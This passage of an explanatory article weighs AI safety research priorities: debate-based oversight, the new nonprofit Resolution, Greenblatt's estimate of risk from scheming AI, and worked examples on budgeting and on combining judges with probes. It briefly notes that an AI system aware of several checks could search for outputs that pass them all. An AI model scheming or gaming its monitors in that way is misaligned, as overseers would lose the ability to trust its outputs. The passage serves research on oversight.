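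Irving agreed with Barnes about the standard, and said that it had distinguished her early experiments from some of the later ones. Jacob Pfau, who then worked with Irving at UK AISI, proposed a different test in reply to Barnes. He expects language models to keep generalising usefully from tasks with checkable answers to looser questions, so he thinks the practical value of debate depends on how much debate training it takes to make that generalisation more reliable. A method could fall well short of Barnes's standard and still pass Pfau's test if a small amount of debate training prevented many mistakes.

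### Who else is doing the work

The value of one more researcher depends on how many are already working on the same thing. In June 2026, Irving, Pfau and others from UK AISI joined researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn, to found the nonprofit Resolution. They believe safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and work on several approaches at once, with an emphasis on theory.

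Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has backed the plan with $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. The grant shows that a large funder found the argument persuasive, but it is not evidence that the research will succeed.

The emphasis on theory is partly due to progress in machine-checkable mathematics. A program can check a formal proof, so Irving expects AI systems to speed up theoretical research more than experiments. Proof methods that look like an alternative to debate could therefore also help researchers design better debates. But the founders point out that someone still has to choose which theorems are worth proving, and that AI systems are not yet as good at this as the best human researchers.

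Greenblatt weighs the size of a problem against how much difference people can make. In a 2026 comment, he guessed that perhaps a third of the risk comes from scheming by AI systems that have not yet made human researchers obsolete, and two-thirds comes later. But he thought the safety community should put about one and a half times as much effort into the earlier risk, because it is much harder to find useful work on the later risk that would not happen anyway. He also thought too few people were trying to make AI systems better at hard-to-check conceptual work. Another commenter replied that there is more to try in such work than in research on scheming, though it blends into making AI systems more capable in general.

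### A hypothetical budget

An invented example shows how these differences affect the choice. Suppose a program, test or outcome can check 60 per cent of the decisions that people will rely on AI systems for, and 40 per cent need a judge. A research team can add either 8 percentage points of reliability to the first group or 5 points to the second:

| | Checkable decisions | Decisions that need a judge |
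|---|---|---|
| Share of all decisions | 60% | 40% |
| Reliability the team could add | 8 points | 5 points |
| Gain if all errors cost the same | 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 | 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 |
| Gain if errors in the second group cost three times as much | 4.8 | 2.0 × 3 = 6.0 |

If all errors are equally harmful, the team should work on checkable decisions, where it would prevent 4.8 errors in every 100 decisions, rather than on judges, where it would prevent 2. If errors in the other decisions are three times as harmful, it should work on judges. The choice changes when they are 2.4 times as harmful. Two people could agree about every experiment on debate, proofs and tests and still disagree about how much more harmful these errors are, because that depends on what they expect the decisions to be about.

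The result also depends on how many decisions fall in each group. If only 10 per cent need a judge, which is closer to how Leike describes his team's work, the gains are 7.2 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. Errors in the second group would then have to do more than 14 times as much harm as errors in the first to justify working on judges. That is possible if one of those decisions is whether to deploy a dangerous system.

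Carlsmith's argument changes the result in another way. Suppose errors in the second group do three times as much harm, but the team's work on checkable decisions also makes the second group slightly more reliable. Each point of improvement there is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so one point raises the total from 4.8 to 6.0 and makes the two choices equal. The checkable work is therefore the better choice if more than one-eighth of its 8-point gain carries over to the second group, but nobody has measured how much would.

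The team could also divide its time. If the easiest improvements come first, half the effort might add 6 points to the first group and the other half 3.5 points to the second. With equal costs, the total gain is 3.6 + 1.4 = 5.0, slightly more than the 4.8 from working only on checkable decisions. With triple costs in the second group, it is 3.6 + 4.2 = 7.8, well above 6.0. This is one of Irving's reasons for not putting everything into a single approach, even if superintelligence seemed very close. He also expects people to keep arguing about how close it is until the end.

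### What a second method adds

The example assumes one check per decision, but developers can use several. Suppose a judge misses 20 per cent of bad outputs and a probe misses 30 per cent. If their errors are independent and developers reject anything that either one flags, only 6 per cent of bad outputs get through (0.2 × 0.3). Combining them also produces more false alarms. If each method wrongly flags 5 per cent of good outputs, together they wrongly flag nearly 10 per cent.

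The value of a better judge then depends on the probe. If researchers cut the judge's miss rate from 20 to 10 per cent, the share of bad outputs that gets past both checks falls from 6 to 3 per cent. Without the probe, the same improvement would have stopped an extra 10 bad outputs in every 100, instead of an extra 3. A researcher who expects good probes therefore has less reason to work on judges, at least for outputs that a probe can assess.

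But if the probe misses everything the judge misses, improving the judge is again worth the full 10 points. The methods most worth combining are those likely to fail for different reasons, such as a judge who reads an argument and a proof checker that ignores it. An AI system that knows both checks could still search for outputs that pass both, so checks that fail independently in ordinary tests may not do so when a system is trying to get past them.

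Irving favours combining scalable oversight with research on how models learn and on personas, the clusters of related traits that models pick up from human writing. In Resolution's plan, each is meant to fill gaps in the others. A proof that honesty is the best strategy in a debate is useless if training never reaches that strategy, and a theory of learning might show when training does reach it. Research on learning and personas might also show when in training a small intervention has a large effect, and debate could help people decide what that intervention should aim for.

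Running several projects also raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If, hypothetically, five independent approaches each had a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. Resolution's approaches are not fully independent, because they all rely on AI systems to speed up the research and must all produce results before superintelligence arrives.
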